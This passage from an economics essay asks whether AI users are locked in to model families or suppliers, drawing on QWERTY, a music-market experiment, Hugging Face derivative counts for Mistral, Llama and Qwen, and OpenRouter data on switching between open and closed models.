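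In comments that the same post quotes, Arthur replied that the debate over QWERTY had become a substitute for the real question, which is "whether economic markets can lock in to inferior outcomes". His model shows that they can under certain assumptions, and evidence about the keyboard cannot refute that, but the model cannot show how often it happens.

David's work on path dependence led him to suggest that governments should help people learn more before they commit themselves, and sometimes delay a commitment that would be hard to reverse. This is nearly the opposite of picking winners, which skeptics often expect the theory to justify. Delay does mean that people go without the benefits of the new technology in the meantime.

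### Would QWERTY win again?

The Scottish economist Neil Kay supported David and Arthur on QWERTY in 2011, but he had changed his mind by 2013, when he published *Rerun the tape of history and QWERTY always wins*. He had searched electronic texts for pairs of letters that would make neighbouring typebars follow each other and jam. QWERTY was so good at keeping such pairs apart that he thought its success was no accident. Kay's *QWERTY and the search for optimality* added that one of the layout's developers kept using the same secret principle to look for further improvements. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, described the layout as part of a deliberate business strategy.

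If Kay is right, a layout like QWERTY had a large advantage from the start on machines with typebars, which weakens the claim that QWERTY won by chance. But that advantage doesn't explain why QWERTY survived after typebars disappeared, since a computer has nothing to jam. Whatever the reason for the original choice, QWERTY could still have survived because typists were trained on it and already used machines that had it.

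Kay's evidence also shows how much a historical case can depend on details that take more than a century to uncover. Jean-Philippe Vergne and Rodolphe Durand had already argued in *The Missing Link Between the Theory and Empirics of Path Dependence* (2010) that such case studies cannot establish path dependence. They call a process path dependent only if its early steps are contingent, meaning they could plausibly have gone another way, and the process then reinforces itself. Such a process ends in lock-in unless something outside disturbs it.

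History runs only once, so a case study can't show what would have happened after a different start. QWERTY could have survived because typists and offices reinforced each other's choices, because it was a good keyboard, or because retraining cost more than it was worth. Vergne and Durand recommended computer simulations, experiments and careful study of what else could have happened. A case study can still help with the last by showing which options people had and why they rejected them.

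### Eight versions of the same music market

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts built a website that let them run the same music market more than once. It offered 48 songs by little-known bands to 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers. Visitors could listen to a song, give it one to five stars and then download it free.

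Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands, so their downloads measured each song's appeal without the influence of other people's choices. The researchers randomly assigned the other visitors to eight "worlds". These visitors also saw how many times people in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs and began with no downloads, so if a song succeeded in one and failed in another, the difference came from chance and from people following each other.

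The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 7,000 people each time. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a list with the most downloaded at the top. In both versions, seeing the download counts made the popular songs more popular and the unpopular ones less popular. It also made the hits harder to predict, because they differed from world to world. Both effects were stronger with the ranked list.

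Appeal still mattered, as the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but those in between could finish almost anywhere. In the *New York Times Magazine* in 2007, Watts gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th out of 48 for appeal but finished first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five most appealing had only about a 50% chance of finishing in its world's top five.

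In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts showed later visitors a false ranking that reversed the real one. Some songs kept part of their false popularity, but the best ones gradually recovered. Visitors also downloaded fewer songs overall. A misleading start can therefore do temporary harm without permanently deciding the outcome.

In the experiment, increasing returns came only from people paying attention to what others had chosen. Downloads don't make a song more useful, whereas an AI model may become more useful when other people publish tools for it. Listeners also didn't have to give up an old song to try a new one, and bands couldn't cut their prices. The music market and Hossain and Morgan's laboratory test both suggest that a much better product can overcome a poor start. In the music market, early luck mattered most among songs of similar appeal, and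 it may also matter most among AI models that are about equally good when they come out.

### Four tests for AI release

Four questions can separate the weaker claims in this debate from the stronger ones. A process is path dependent if the answer to both of the first two is yes. The other two concern lock-in and market failure.

1. Was the early choice contingent? It need not have been random. David also counted deliberate decisions, provided that the people making them gave little weight to the consequences that later mattered. A leak could qualify, and so could a company's decision to publish weights for reasons specific to that month. There must be evidence that another choice was realistic, and that it would have led somewhere different.

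2. Did adoption feed on itself? A growing number of downloads isn't enough, because a good model would attract users even if they ignored each other. The evidence has to show that earlier users made the model more attractive to later ones, for example by publishing adapters or training staff who then took their skills to other companies.

3. Did the leader survive a better rival? Betamax didn't, and nobody has shown convincingly that QWERTY faced one. "Better" has to mean better for the people choosing, including on price and reliability, and they must have had time to respond. If users move soon after a better model appears, they were not locked in, however popular the old model was.

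4. Did anyone know of a better outcome that people could afford to reach? The cost has to include switching, persuading others to switch and, if a government is involved, making and enforcing the rule. The answer can also change over time. When a technology is new, changing course may be cheap but few people know enough to say which course is better. By the time they know, the change may cost more than it is worth.

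## Are developers locked in to one family of open models?

Developers who adapt open models have changed their favourite family twice since the end of 2023, from Mistral to Llama and then to Qwen, so permanent lock-in to one family looks unlikely. But Qwen's lead is bigger than Mistral's or Llama's was. People also still download Llama models tens of millions of times a month, so earlier choices may last longer than the changes of favourite suggest.

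### How a family could entrench itself

Suppose a small company wants a model to sort its customers' emails. It picks a Qwen model because someone has published a compressed copy that fits on the company's only server, with a tutorial on fine-tuning it. The company publishes its own fine-tuned version, and an employee posts a fix for a bug in the software that runs it. The next company then finds slightly more help with Qwen than the first one did. If many companies do this, software makers and hosting services will test their products on Qwen first, because most of their users run it. Rival families will become less convenient to use, even if their models are just as good.

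Parts of this loop already exist. In the summer 2026 report that Constellation Research quoted, Hugging Face named Qwen as the largest source of derivatives, followed by Google and Unsloth. Unsloth is a community account that publishes compressed copies of models and versions prepared for fine-tuning, many based on Qwen. New Qwen users can use Unsloth's work without paying Alibaba or Unsloth.

Alibaba has also made it easy for developers to stay with Qwen. It has released more than 460 open Qwen models, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes how they came to cover many sizes and tasks, with frequent updates. The analyst firm theCUBE Research thinks a full range like this is more likely to become a standard than one impressive large model, because developers can move from a small local model to a large hosted one within the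 same family. That is plausible, but Llama 3 also came in a range of sizes, and many developers still chose other models a year later.

### What a developer can take to a rival family

The loop can trap people only if the help that builds up around one family is of little use with another. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied what people do with open models, using posts from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running them on one's own computer. They collected 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025, sorted them by topic with software, and closely read 134 of the most discussed.

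Forum members repeatedly praised tools that work with many models, such as llama.cpp, which runs compressed models on ordinary computers. When updates to such programs stopped older model files from working, members backed a common file format called GGUF, and one built a more stable variant of llama.cpp called KoboldCpp. Others worked on shared ways to test systems that look up documents before answering. The tools, file format and test methods all remain useful to a developer who switches to another model family.

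The forum and llama.cpp are both named after Meta's Llama, the model the work began with. Some forum members thought Llama had given Meta an early-mover advantage because it prompted a wave of projects that became industry standards. But llama.cpp, which volunteers first wrote for Llama, now also runs Qwen models and has made it easier to use models from a competitor of Meta.

Fine-tuned weights don't transfer in this way. One member of the forum published a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM and its training method, and others donated computing power to train versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights. None of those weights would work inside a Qwen model, but someone could reuse the method and the training examples. Similarly, DeepSeek trained both Qwen and Llama models on answers from R1 in January 2025. A developer who has kept the training data can therefore move to a new family by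 paying for another round of training and testing.

The same developer would also have to retrain to move from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. Derivatives therefore tie developers to a particular model more than to its family, and each new generation gives them an occasion to look at rivals. Some less tangible things do carry over within a family, such as familiarity with its prompt format, a licence that the company's lawyers have already read, and confidence that its maker will publish another version.

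Members of r/LocalLLaMA are probably more willing to switch than most users, because they enjoy trying new models and few of them need a security department to approve a change. The posts were also written before Qwen's lead became very large. However, Lee and colleagues cite research on Hugging Face by Choksi and colleagues, who also found that users switch models as new ones beat old ones.

### From Mistral to Llama to Qwen

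In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) measured these moves across about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. They counted downloads from Hugging Face and, separately, derivatives with more than five downloads whose uploaders had named one of the tracked models as the parent. They left out copies merely repackaged to run locally, so the derivative count mostly reflects people who had adapted a model for their own purposes.

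| Family | Models behind its rise | Highest monthly share of new derivatives | Share in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral 7B, Mixtral | 57% (December 2023) | 4% at most |
| Llama (Meta) | Llama 3 and 3.1 | 44% (August 2024) | 11% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Qwen 2.5, 3 and 3.5 | 69% (February 2026) | 69% |

European models accounted for 58% of new derivatives in January 2024, almost entirely because of Mistral, but only 4% by February 2026, so Mistral's share was by then at most 4%. Qwen's share was 1% in January 2024. Lambert and Brand date its rise to the release of Qwen 2.5 that September, a month after Llama's best month. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen 3, and Qwen kept gaining.

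Downloads changed more slowly. Llama had its largest lead in total downloads in the first quarter of 2025, when its share of new derivatives had already peaked. Qwen didn't overtake it until September 2025, with 325.4 million downloads to 323.7 million. By March 2026, Qwen had 942.1 million and Llama 476.0 million. People starting new projects seem to have switched first, while existing software kept downloading the models it already used.

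The fastest changes were on OpenRouter, where customers rent models. Llama's share of the tokens that open models processed there fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. DeepSeek's share fell from 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% in January 2026, when a model that the phone maker Xiaomi had released in December had 27.2%. OpenRouter customers can change models by editing a name in a request, without retraining an adapter or replacing a server, so it makes sense that leads end soonest there.

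OpenRouter supplied data for only the ten most-used open models each month, so Llama's zero means that none of its models made the list. Some customers may still have used them. Qwen's 69% comes from the month Alibaba released Qwen 3.5. Lambert and Brand describe its share from May 2025 to March 2026 as at least 40% and growing slowly, which better reflects its usual share.

Download counts have bigger problems. Any request for a model's files counts as a download, so a program that fetches a small model for every test can add thousands, while a company that downloads a large model once and serves it to a million customers adds one. The counts also leave out downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from the data up to July 2025 but not from the later data, which may exaggerate later growth. Derivative counts avoid most of these problems,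 though spam inflated Qwen's share in June 2024.

A more basic limit is that the shares are totals and don't track individual developers. Total downloads of the tracked models grew from 339 million to 2.04 billion in the year to March 2026. If most of the newcomers chose Qwen, Llama's share would have fallen even if every Llama user had stayed. In Arthur's model, an early lead captures later adopters. Qwen overtaking Llama is good evidence that this didn't happen here, but much weaker evidence about how hard it was for developers who had already built on Llama to leave.

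### The users who stayed

Meta released few open models in the year to March 2026, and Google added few to its Gemma family. Even so, each kept about 10% of new derivatives, more than any other family except Qwen. Because these derivatives are new, old software that nobody has updated can't explain them. Some developers may have training scripts and tests that suit Meta's Llama models, or want results they can compare with earlier research. Others may prefer an American supplier. Only the first group is locked in to any degree, and the derivative counts don't distinguish between the two groups.

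Llama also kept getting many downloads after it had supposedly gone out of fashion. The family added about 152 million between September 2025 and March 2026, or roughly 25 million a month. Fortune reported that, by Hugging Face's own count, Meta's models had 227 million downloads in 2026 as of mid-August, compared with 418 million for Google's.

Old models also rank high in the download charts. In May 2026 the most downloaded model with 7 to 9 billion weights was a version of Llama 3.1 from July 2024, with 152.4 million downloads. A version of Mistral 7B was fifth, and Llama 2, from July 2023, was ninth. No model from 2026 had reached the 25 most downloaded by August, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). But these charts count every download since release, so an old model can stay near the top for years after most people stop choosing it. Some of its downloads may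 also come from software that fetches it automatically, as Longpre and colleagues found with even older models.

Downloads are also concentrated in a small share of models. In its spring report, Hugging Face found that the top 200 models, about 0.01% of those on the site, accounted for 49.6% of downloads. Its summer report found that 1.5% of repositories, the pages that each hold one model, accounted for 99.2%. This concentration is compatible with rapid change, because the most downloaded models can differ from month to month. It also has little to do with the competition between Llama and Qwen. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads, and many of them do routine jobs such as search or tagging. When Laufer and colleagues collected their data, the most downloaded model on the site was one that detects explicit images.

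Developers' attention shifts to new models much faster than their installed software changes. Hugging Face reported that interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. It also observed that organisations which stop improving their models tend to lose share quickly. A developer with a working system can still keep the old model, since the weights are already on disk and nobody can withdraw them. Keeping it brings no added disadvantage until a newer model would do the job noticeably better.

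### Counting Qwen's descendants

Alibaba says that developers have made more than 300,000 derivatives of Qwen, while Hugging Face counted 151,448 in its summer report. Part of the difference is probably that Alibaba also distributes Qwen through ModelScope, whereas CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, describes the smaller figure as the number on Hugging Face alone. The definition of a derivative also matters, since Hugging Face's spring count was far higher when it included every model tagged Qwen. A company advertising its ecosystem has a reason to choose the wider definition, and Fortune's report of Alibaba's emailed statement gives no breakdown of the total.

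Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, whereas Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion for 2026 (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам*, on the Russian technology site iXBT). Qwen is well ahead of Google and Meta on either count.

Hugging Face counted 2.6 times as many derivatives of Qwen as of Meta's models, and 4.7 times as many as of Llama specifically. Google's models had 82,506. About 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day throughout the first seven months of 2026, so the rate didn't depend on individual launches. The Qwen total had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey. That suggests the daily rate stayed roughly the same.

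Qwen looks less dominant when its derivatives are compared with all new models on Hugging Face. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports Hugging Face figures showing that the platform grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million public models in those seven months. That is about 2,500 new models a day, of which Qwen's derivatives made up only 7 or 8%. Lambert and Brand's 69% is a share of new work based on major language models, while the platform total also includes image models, speech models and many uploads with no listed parent model. Both percentages measure shares of models, not developers, and one enthusiast can upload dozens of derivatives.

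The same article reports that most of the American open models with over 100 billion weights released in that period were adaptations of Chinese ones. Many came from the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, which convert popular models to run well on their own hardware. This shows how widely companies use Chinese models, but a chipmaker has little reason to stick with one family, because it could convert another if customers switched.

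In a study of 1.86 million models, Laufer and colleagues plotted the growth of the ten largest family trees on Hugging Face and found S-shaped curves, with growth that started slowly, sped up and then levelled off. A tree generally grows from one base model, so a new generation of Qwen can start a new tree while the old one stops growing. The shape of the curves alone can't show that each derivative attracted the next. People copying each other could produce it, but so could a limited group of interested developers hearing about a model at different times.

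They also compared the labels that describe each model, such as its task, language and licence. Models in the same tree had more in common than models picked at random, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more alike than a parent and its child. Different developers were apparently making the same kinds of change. They tended to narrow multilingual models to English, write less documentation and choose more permissive licences. Some replaced Meta's Llama 3 licence with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, sometimes in breach of the original terms.

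So a parent model doesn't fix what its descendants become, and developers seem to respond more to their own users' needs than to the original company's plans. That weakens one route to lock-in, because a company can't easily hold an ecosystem together with a licence that many people ignore. A large business that fears a lawsuit is less free to ignore a licence than a hobbyist is, though. The labels also don't describe the weights, where the parent's influence may be much stronger.

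### Is Qwen's lead different?

Qwen's lead looks more like a third temporary lead than a lock-in, although it hasn't faced as hard a challenge as the other two. The four tests for path dependence support this view to different degrees.

The evidence that Qwen's rise was contingent is weak. Chinese open models overtook American ones in December 2024 on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. DeepSeek's V3 was the model that took the lead, but DeepSeek didn't become the usual base for fine-tuning. Its main models are too large for most developers to adapt. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and Qwen has 44% of that market. DeepSeek has 47% of the market for models above 250 billion. Alibaba offered good models in sizes that people could afford to run,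 which explains much of its success without appealing to chance. Meta might have kept more of those users if it had continued to publish strong small models, but a case for path dependence would need evidence about Meta's options at the time.

Qwen's adoption probably encouraged further adoption to some extent. Unsloth's compressed copies and the steady flow of derivatives make Qwen easier to use, and Hugging Face describes Qwen as part of developers' default workflow. Separating this effect from the appeal of the models themselves would require comparing models of similar quality and size with different amounts of community support. Much of that support, such as the tools on r/LocalLLaMA, also helps rival families.

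If developers were strongly attached to families, new models from popular families would start with a large advantage and newcomers would struggle. Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric allows a rough check. It divides a model's downloads a certain number of days after release by those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age:

relative adoption = the model's downloads after *t* days ÷ downloads of the tenth-placed model after *t* days

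A score of 1 means that a model has as many downloads as the tenth-place model in its class. Qwen 3.5's 4-billion-weight version had 166,000 downloads after a week, compared with about 24,000 for tenth place, so it scored about 7. That is consistent with an advantage for established families. But OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months, although OpenAI had published no language model weights since GPT-2. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 throughout the monitoring period, despite its famous name, and MiniMax M2.1, from another Chinese company, fell from 4.2 to 0.8 in three months. OpenAI's success shows that a company can attract users without an existing family of open models, but OpenAI was already well known, so its success doesn't prove that any company could do the same.

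Mistral and Llama both lost their lead when developers found models they preferred, which suggests developers weren't locked in to either. The evidence on Qwen is less clear. By May 2026, GPT-OSS 20B had 68.3 million downloads, the most of any model with 10 to 50 billion weights and well ahead of any single Qwen model in that range. Yet the four Qwen models in the top ten had 111 million between them, and Alibaba still led easily among smaller models. No rival has yet matched Qwen's whole range while Alibaba kept updating it. Lock-in would be a much more convincing explanation if Alibaba slowed its releases, as Meta did, and most new projects still used old Qwen models when clearly better alternatives were available.

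The last test is whether a better outcome is within reach. None of this evidence shows that developers would be better off with Llama or Mistral, or that Qwen's popularity prevents them from trying those models. For a developer who has kept good training data, leaving Qwen may take little more work than the next upgrade would. It could take much more for a company with dozens of fine-tuned models, each of which would need new tests and approvals, but download counts can't show how many such companies there are.

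## Are customers of closed models locked in?

Developers who download weights can switch model families fairly easily, but most businesses that use AI through an API rent closed models and never hold the weights. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) examines purchases from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, which rents out both kinds of model. Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue, although they cost around six times as much per token. Their lead in quality looked small. On GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones. In the first half of 2025, an open model took 13 weeks on average to match the best closed score.

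Lock-in could explain why customers kept paying for closed models, and some probably do find it expensive to leave. But others had good reasons to pay more, and much of OpenRouter's traffic moved to open models in 2026.

Open models' small share of revenue adds little to the puzzle, because it mostly follows from the price gap. They had 20.7% of the tokens at 15.7% of the closed price, which implies about 4% of revenue, the share they actually earned. Even with half of all tokens, they would earn only about 14% of revenue at the same relative price.

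### Where the $25 billion comes from

Nagle and Yue estimated that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by choosing open models. For each week from June to August, they looked for open models that beat a closed model on a benchmark and cost less. Wherever they found such a pair, they recalculated the bill as if every customer of the closed model had switched. For example, Qwen 235B scored 0.75 on GPQA and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.67 and cost $2.00. Customers still used GPT-4.1 far more.

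They repeated this with four benchmarks and three ways of choosing between several suitable open models: the best performer, the cheapest or the best value. The total bill fell by between 57% and 80%, with a median of 70.6%. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market, so they applied the median to an estimate of what all customers spent on model APIs that year:

$35.1 billion × 70.6% ≈ $24.8 billion

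The market estimate is uncertain. It starts from a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that put spending in the first half of the year at $8.6 billion, and assumes that spending roughly tripled in the second half. Two other methods gave larger market estimates and savings of up to $48.3 billion. The percentage is also uncertain because it comes from OpenRouter's customers. Nagle and Yue expect these customers to be more open to alternatives than most, which would make the savings estimate too low. But large companies that buy directly from OpenAI may also need things that OpenRouter's customers don't.

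Nagle acknowledged in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* (Eastwood) that the estimate leaves out the cost of switching. It also leaves out anything customers value that benchmarks don't measure, such as reliability. Part of the estimated saving comes from replacing an old model rather than from openness, since some customers could have moved to a newer closed model that was both better and cheaper.

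### What changed in 2026

Some figures published in 2026 describe 2025. In July, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that open models had about a third of usage and 4% of revenue, but the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* gives Mozilla's usage figure as 20%. According to Carey's *Mozilla Report* (2026), Mozilla used a large OpenRouter dataset, which dates from 2025, and cited Nagle and Yue. The 20% and 4% are probably Nagle and Yue's averages, which they closely match.

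In more recent OpenRouter data, Chinese open models grew from a small fraction of usage in March 2026 to more than half within months, according to Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. OpenRouter's income per token fell by about 60% as customers bought cheaper tokens. Giveaways account for some of the growth in open models, as Dataconomy noted of MiniMax M2.5, but they are unlikely to explain a change this big.

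The shift may not last. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025) that open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as programmers took up a closed model, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1. Their August figure is well above Nagle and Yue's range of 15–30% for that summer, so the measured share also depends on how researchers count.

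Some large companies are also moving work to open models. The telecoms company AT&T runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and wants to reach 70% within a year, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese article based on *Financial Times* reporting. The dating app Tinder expected in January to spend $1 million on AI over the year, but by July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year and had begun sending some requests to open models. These companies may be unusual. Scott Likens of the consultancy PwC said in Kulp's *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (2026) that clients often asked about open models but that he did not yet see them in use at scale.

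### What a customer has to redo

Suppose an insurer uses Claude to process claims and wants to move to another supplier's model. Its switching cost has several parts, which may change in different ways as models work more as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

| Part of the cost | What the insurer must do | Likely effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tests | Rewrite instructions tuned to Claude and check the results again | Rises, because tests must cover long sequences of actions |
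| Integrations | Reconnect the model to the claims database, email and other systems | More connections, but shared standards make each one cheaper |
| Security approval | Review the new supplier and decide what its model may access | Rises, because an agent can change records as well as read them |
| Contracts | Wait for any spending commitment to end, or pay twice | Little direct effect |
| Staff habits | Learn where the new model fails and how to instruct it | Habits form around the agent software more than the model |
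| Stored context | Move saved files, past conversations and notes on how the firm works | Rises if the old supplier holds them in a form that others can't use |

The evidence of lock-in is strongest for prompts and security. Nagle and Yue describe companies that have tuned their prompts so closely to one model's quirks that switching is costly even when another model is cheaper. On security, Carey reports Mozilla's finding that only 21% of companies have mature rules for governing agents, and that no portable standard exists for what an agent may do unattended. The insurer would therefore have to set those limits again with each supplier. Lock-in from contracts and stored context is harder to assess because companies rarely publish their contract terms or what it costs to move their records.

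Agents could also make it easier to switch models, because they can rewrite prompts and run the old tests on a new model. On balance, agents could either increase or reduce the lock-in that comes from prompts and tests.

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), a survey of 100 large companies by the venture capital firm a16z, concludes that switching costs are rising. Its evidence is that many OpenAI customers still use older models because they "work well enough", but these customers may simply be satisfied. Customers of open models also keep using older versions. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found more requests for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 than for the newer V3.2, and heavy use of Qwen 2.5.

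Nearly all of these costs would also apply if the insurer moved from Claude to GPT, so they tie it to a supplier more than to closed models. Moving to an open model adds the work of choosing a host or running the machines. In Mozilla's survey of more than 950 developers, 79% used open models, but 51% had put one into production, compared with 63% for closed models. The gap was wider at large companies, where 57% had put an open model into production and 73% a closed one. Developers who had given up on open models most often blamed integration, maintenance and complexity.

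A company buying its first model would face that extra work too. The work continues for as long as a company uses open models, and it can deter customers from using open models even when nothing ties them to their current supplier.

### Good reasons to pay more

Benchmarks of short questions may understate how much better closed models are at long tasks. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, an analysis from early 2026, argues that public benchmarks miss many of the leading models' most impressive gains. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks, Carey reports scores of 83.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 67.9% for the best open model.

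A gap of that size can justify a much higher price. Suppose one attempt at a task costs 60 cents with the closed model and 10 cents with the open one, and they succeed at those rates. If each failure takes $20 of an employee's time to fix, the average cost is:

- closed: $0.60 + 16.6% × $20 = $3.92
- open: $0.10 + 32.1% × $20 = $6.52

If a failure costs only $1, the open model costs 42 cents and the closed one 77 cents. They cost the same when a failure costs about $3.20. So a company could reasonably use a closed model for insurance claims and an open one for sorting emails. Vinay Kuruvila, Tinder's chief technology officer, considers today's leading closed models good enough for about 90% of its tasks. If open models become that good, there will be little reason to pay extra for closed models on those tasks.

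Customers also pay for support and for someone to hold responsible. Nagle and Yue suggest that an established developer may offer legal recourse that a small hosting company can't. In a16z's survey, more than a third of companies preferred closed models, citing the pace of improvement, a shortage of in-house AI staff and data security. About 65% preferred established suppliers when they had the choice, partly because buying from them was simpler. a16z invests in OpenAI and did not choose its respondents at random, but these are ordinary reasons for a large company to pay more.

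Other customers may not know what they could save. Nagle has met companies that believe an open model would expose their private data, though they can run one entirely on their own servers. New models also appear so often that a busy team may not notice a better one. Better information would help these customers, but it would do little for a company that knows about the alternative and can't afford to switch.

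Customers respond weakly to price even when switching is easy, such as when they only change the host of an open model. Demirer and colleagues estimated that when a host on OpenRouter cuts its price by 10%, its usage rises by only about 11%. Part of that rise comes from OpenRouter's software, which can pick hosts automatically. Some customers may stay with a more expensive host because it is faster or more reliable, or because they don't check prices daily. So customers' slowness to move from closed models to cheaper open ones doesn't by itself show that they are locked in.

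### Do customers actually switch?

AI suppliers' shares of business usage have changed quickly. Menlo Ventures (2025), which invests in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share halved in two years, to 25% in mid-2025, when Anthropic had 32%. At least some of this change came from companies switching suppliers, since an earlier Menlo survey, quoted by Willison (2024), found that some had replaced GPT-4 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The most common reasons companies gave for changing models were security and safety (46%), price (44%) and performance (42%).

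Most of that movement was from one closed model to another. In Menlo's mid-2025 figures, Llama had 9% of business usage and DeepSeek 1%. Large customers were evidently not tied to OpenAI, but they continued to strongly prefer closed models, at least until the cost pressures of 2026.

Market shares can also change without any customers leaving. Demirer and colleagues found that Grok Code Fast 1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly on OpenRouter without immediately taking usage from other models. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mainly replaced older ones, as Anthropic's customers readily upgraded but stayed with the company. That could reflect either loyalty to a good product or the difficulty of switching suppliers.

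Many companies use several suppliers, but perhaps not equally. In a16z's survey, 81% were testing or using at least three model families, up from 68% in the previous survey. In usage records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service up to June 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used only one model in a given month, and most of the others put over 90% of their usage on one. They interpret this as experimentation. However, Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so a firm that appeared to rely on one model could have been using Claude elsewhere.

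Three kinds of evidence would help to separate lock-in from preference:

- New customers. They have no old prompts or integrations to replace. If they choose closed models as often as similar existing customers do, switching costs can't explain much of the choice.
- Price changes. If a closed developer raised its prices and only customers with few integrations left, that would point to lock-in. If customers with many integrations left just as readily, it would count against it.
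- Interruptions. Anthropic's Fable 5 went offline temporarily in June 2026, which forced its users to try something else. Users who stayed with the replacement afterwards had probably been held back by habit or ignorance. Those who returned probably preferred Fable, unless they had never fully moved.

OpenRouter and the large cloud companies have the records to run such tests, though a customer's spending elsewhere would still be missing.

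Customers can also benefit from competition without switching. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that speakers at the publication's conference credited open models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI with keeping business customers' costs down. A developer has little reason to cut prices for customers who can't leave, so these cuts suggest that at least some customers can.

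### What makes leaving cheaper

Each developer's API has its own format, so software written for one may not work with another. Routing services solve this by accepting requests in a single format and translating them for whichever model the customer names. OpenRouter, one such service, charges 5.5% on the credits customers buy and lets them name a fallback model in case their first choice fails. Asplund distinguishes public marketplaces like OpenRouter from gateways that a company runs behind its own firewall, which may suit a bank or hospital better.

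Routing makes it easy to send a request to a new model, but the answer may be worse. The insurer would still need to test the model on its own insurance claims and perhaps rewrite its prompts.

The Model Context Protocol makes integrations reusable across models. Anthropic introduced it, and a body under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports shared software, now maintains it. The insurer writes a small program, called a server, for its claims database. The server gives any compatible agent a list of actions, such as "find a claim", and the agent sends back its choice in a standard form. If the insurer changes model, it can keep the same server. Connecting three models to 20 systems could take 60 separate connectors without a standard, but takes 20 servers and three compatible agents with one.

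Carey reports that monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits rose from 2 million to 97 million in 16 months, and that companies run more than 10,000 active servers. As with model downloads, automated software may account for many of the kit downloads. Foundation control makes it harder for one developer to change the standard in its own favour, though any developer can still add features that work only with its own models. The protocol also doesn't transfer prompts, permissions or an agent's accumulated notes. Researchers found more than 30 security flaws in it during its first eight weeks under the foundation, so connecting a new agent still requires a security review.

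Some customers prepare to leave a vendor before they commit to it. The Eclipse Foundation's *Open source has won. Now comes the hard part* reports that 55% of organisations in a 2026 survey named avoiding dependence on one vendor as a main reason for using open-source software. The survey covered software in general, but a company worried about such dependence can keep its prompts, tests and records in its own systems when it adopts an AI model.

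### The software above the model

As models become easier to swap, customers may become more tied to the software that runs them. Mozilla argues that this software, the harness, now matters more than the model because it controls what an agent can see, remember and do, and that changing it can affect performance more than changing the model. Mozilla promotes open-source software, so it has an interest in this argument. But permissions, stored context and staff habits, which seem most likely to make switching harder over time, do tend to build up in the harness.

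Many companies buy a finished application and leave the choice of model to its maker. In a16z's survey, Microsoft 365 Copilot was the leading chat product at large companies, and GitHub Copilot, also from Microsoft, was the leading programming tool. Leaving Microsoft might be harder for a company whose staff use these products every day than changing the underlying model would be for Microsoft.

How a harness affects open models depends on who makes it. A team that has organised its work around Claude Code has another reason to keep using Anthropic's models. Cursor's users can change models without changing tools, and Demirer and colleagues found that users of the same coding app do choose different models. If the maker of such an app chooses the model for its customers, it could move thousands of them to an open one without asking them to rewrite their prompts.

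Users can also lose their attachment to an application quickly. The a16z survey cites an earlier one in which software developers' rating of Microsoft Copilot, on a scale of willingness to recommend it, dropped by 48 points after they tried Cursor. Their employers had already approved Copilot and connected it to their systems, but many of the developers seem not to have known how much better another tool could be.

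## Why do developers switch between open and closed release?

Customers can be slow to leave closed models, but some developers have changed how they release their own models within months. Meta launched its leading model without weights in April 2026 but was publishing weights again by August. OpenAI kept its new language models closed for more than five years before releasing open weights in August 2025. Both companies now publish the weights of some models but withhold those of their strongest. Money, safety and competition seem to explain these choices better than each company's past releases do.

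### OpenAI's return to open weights

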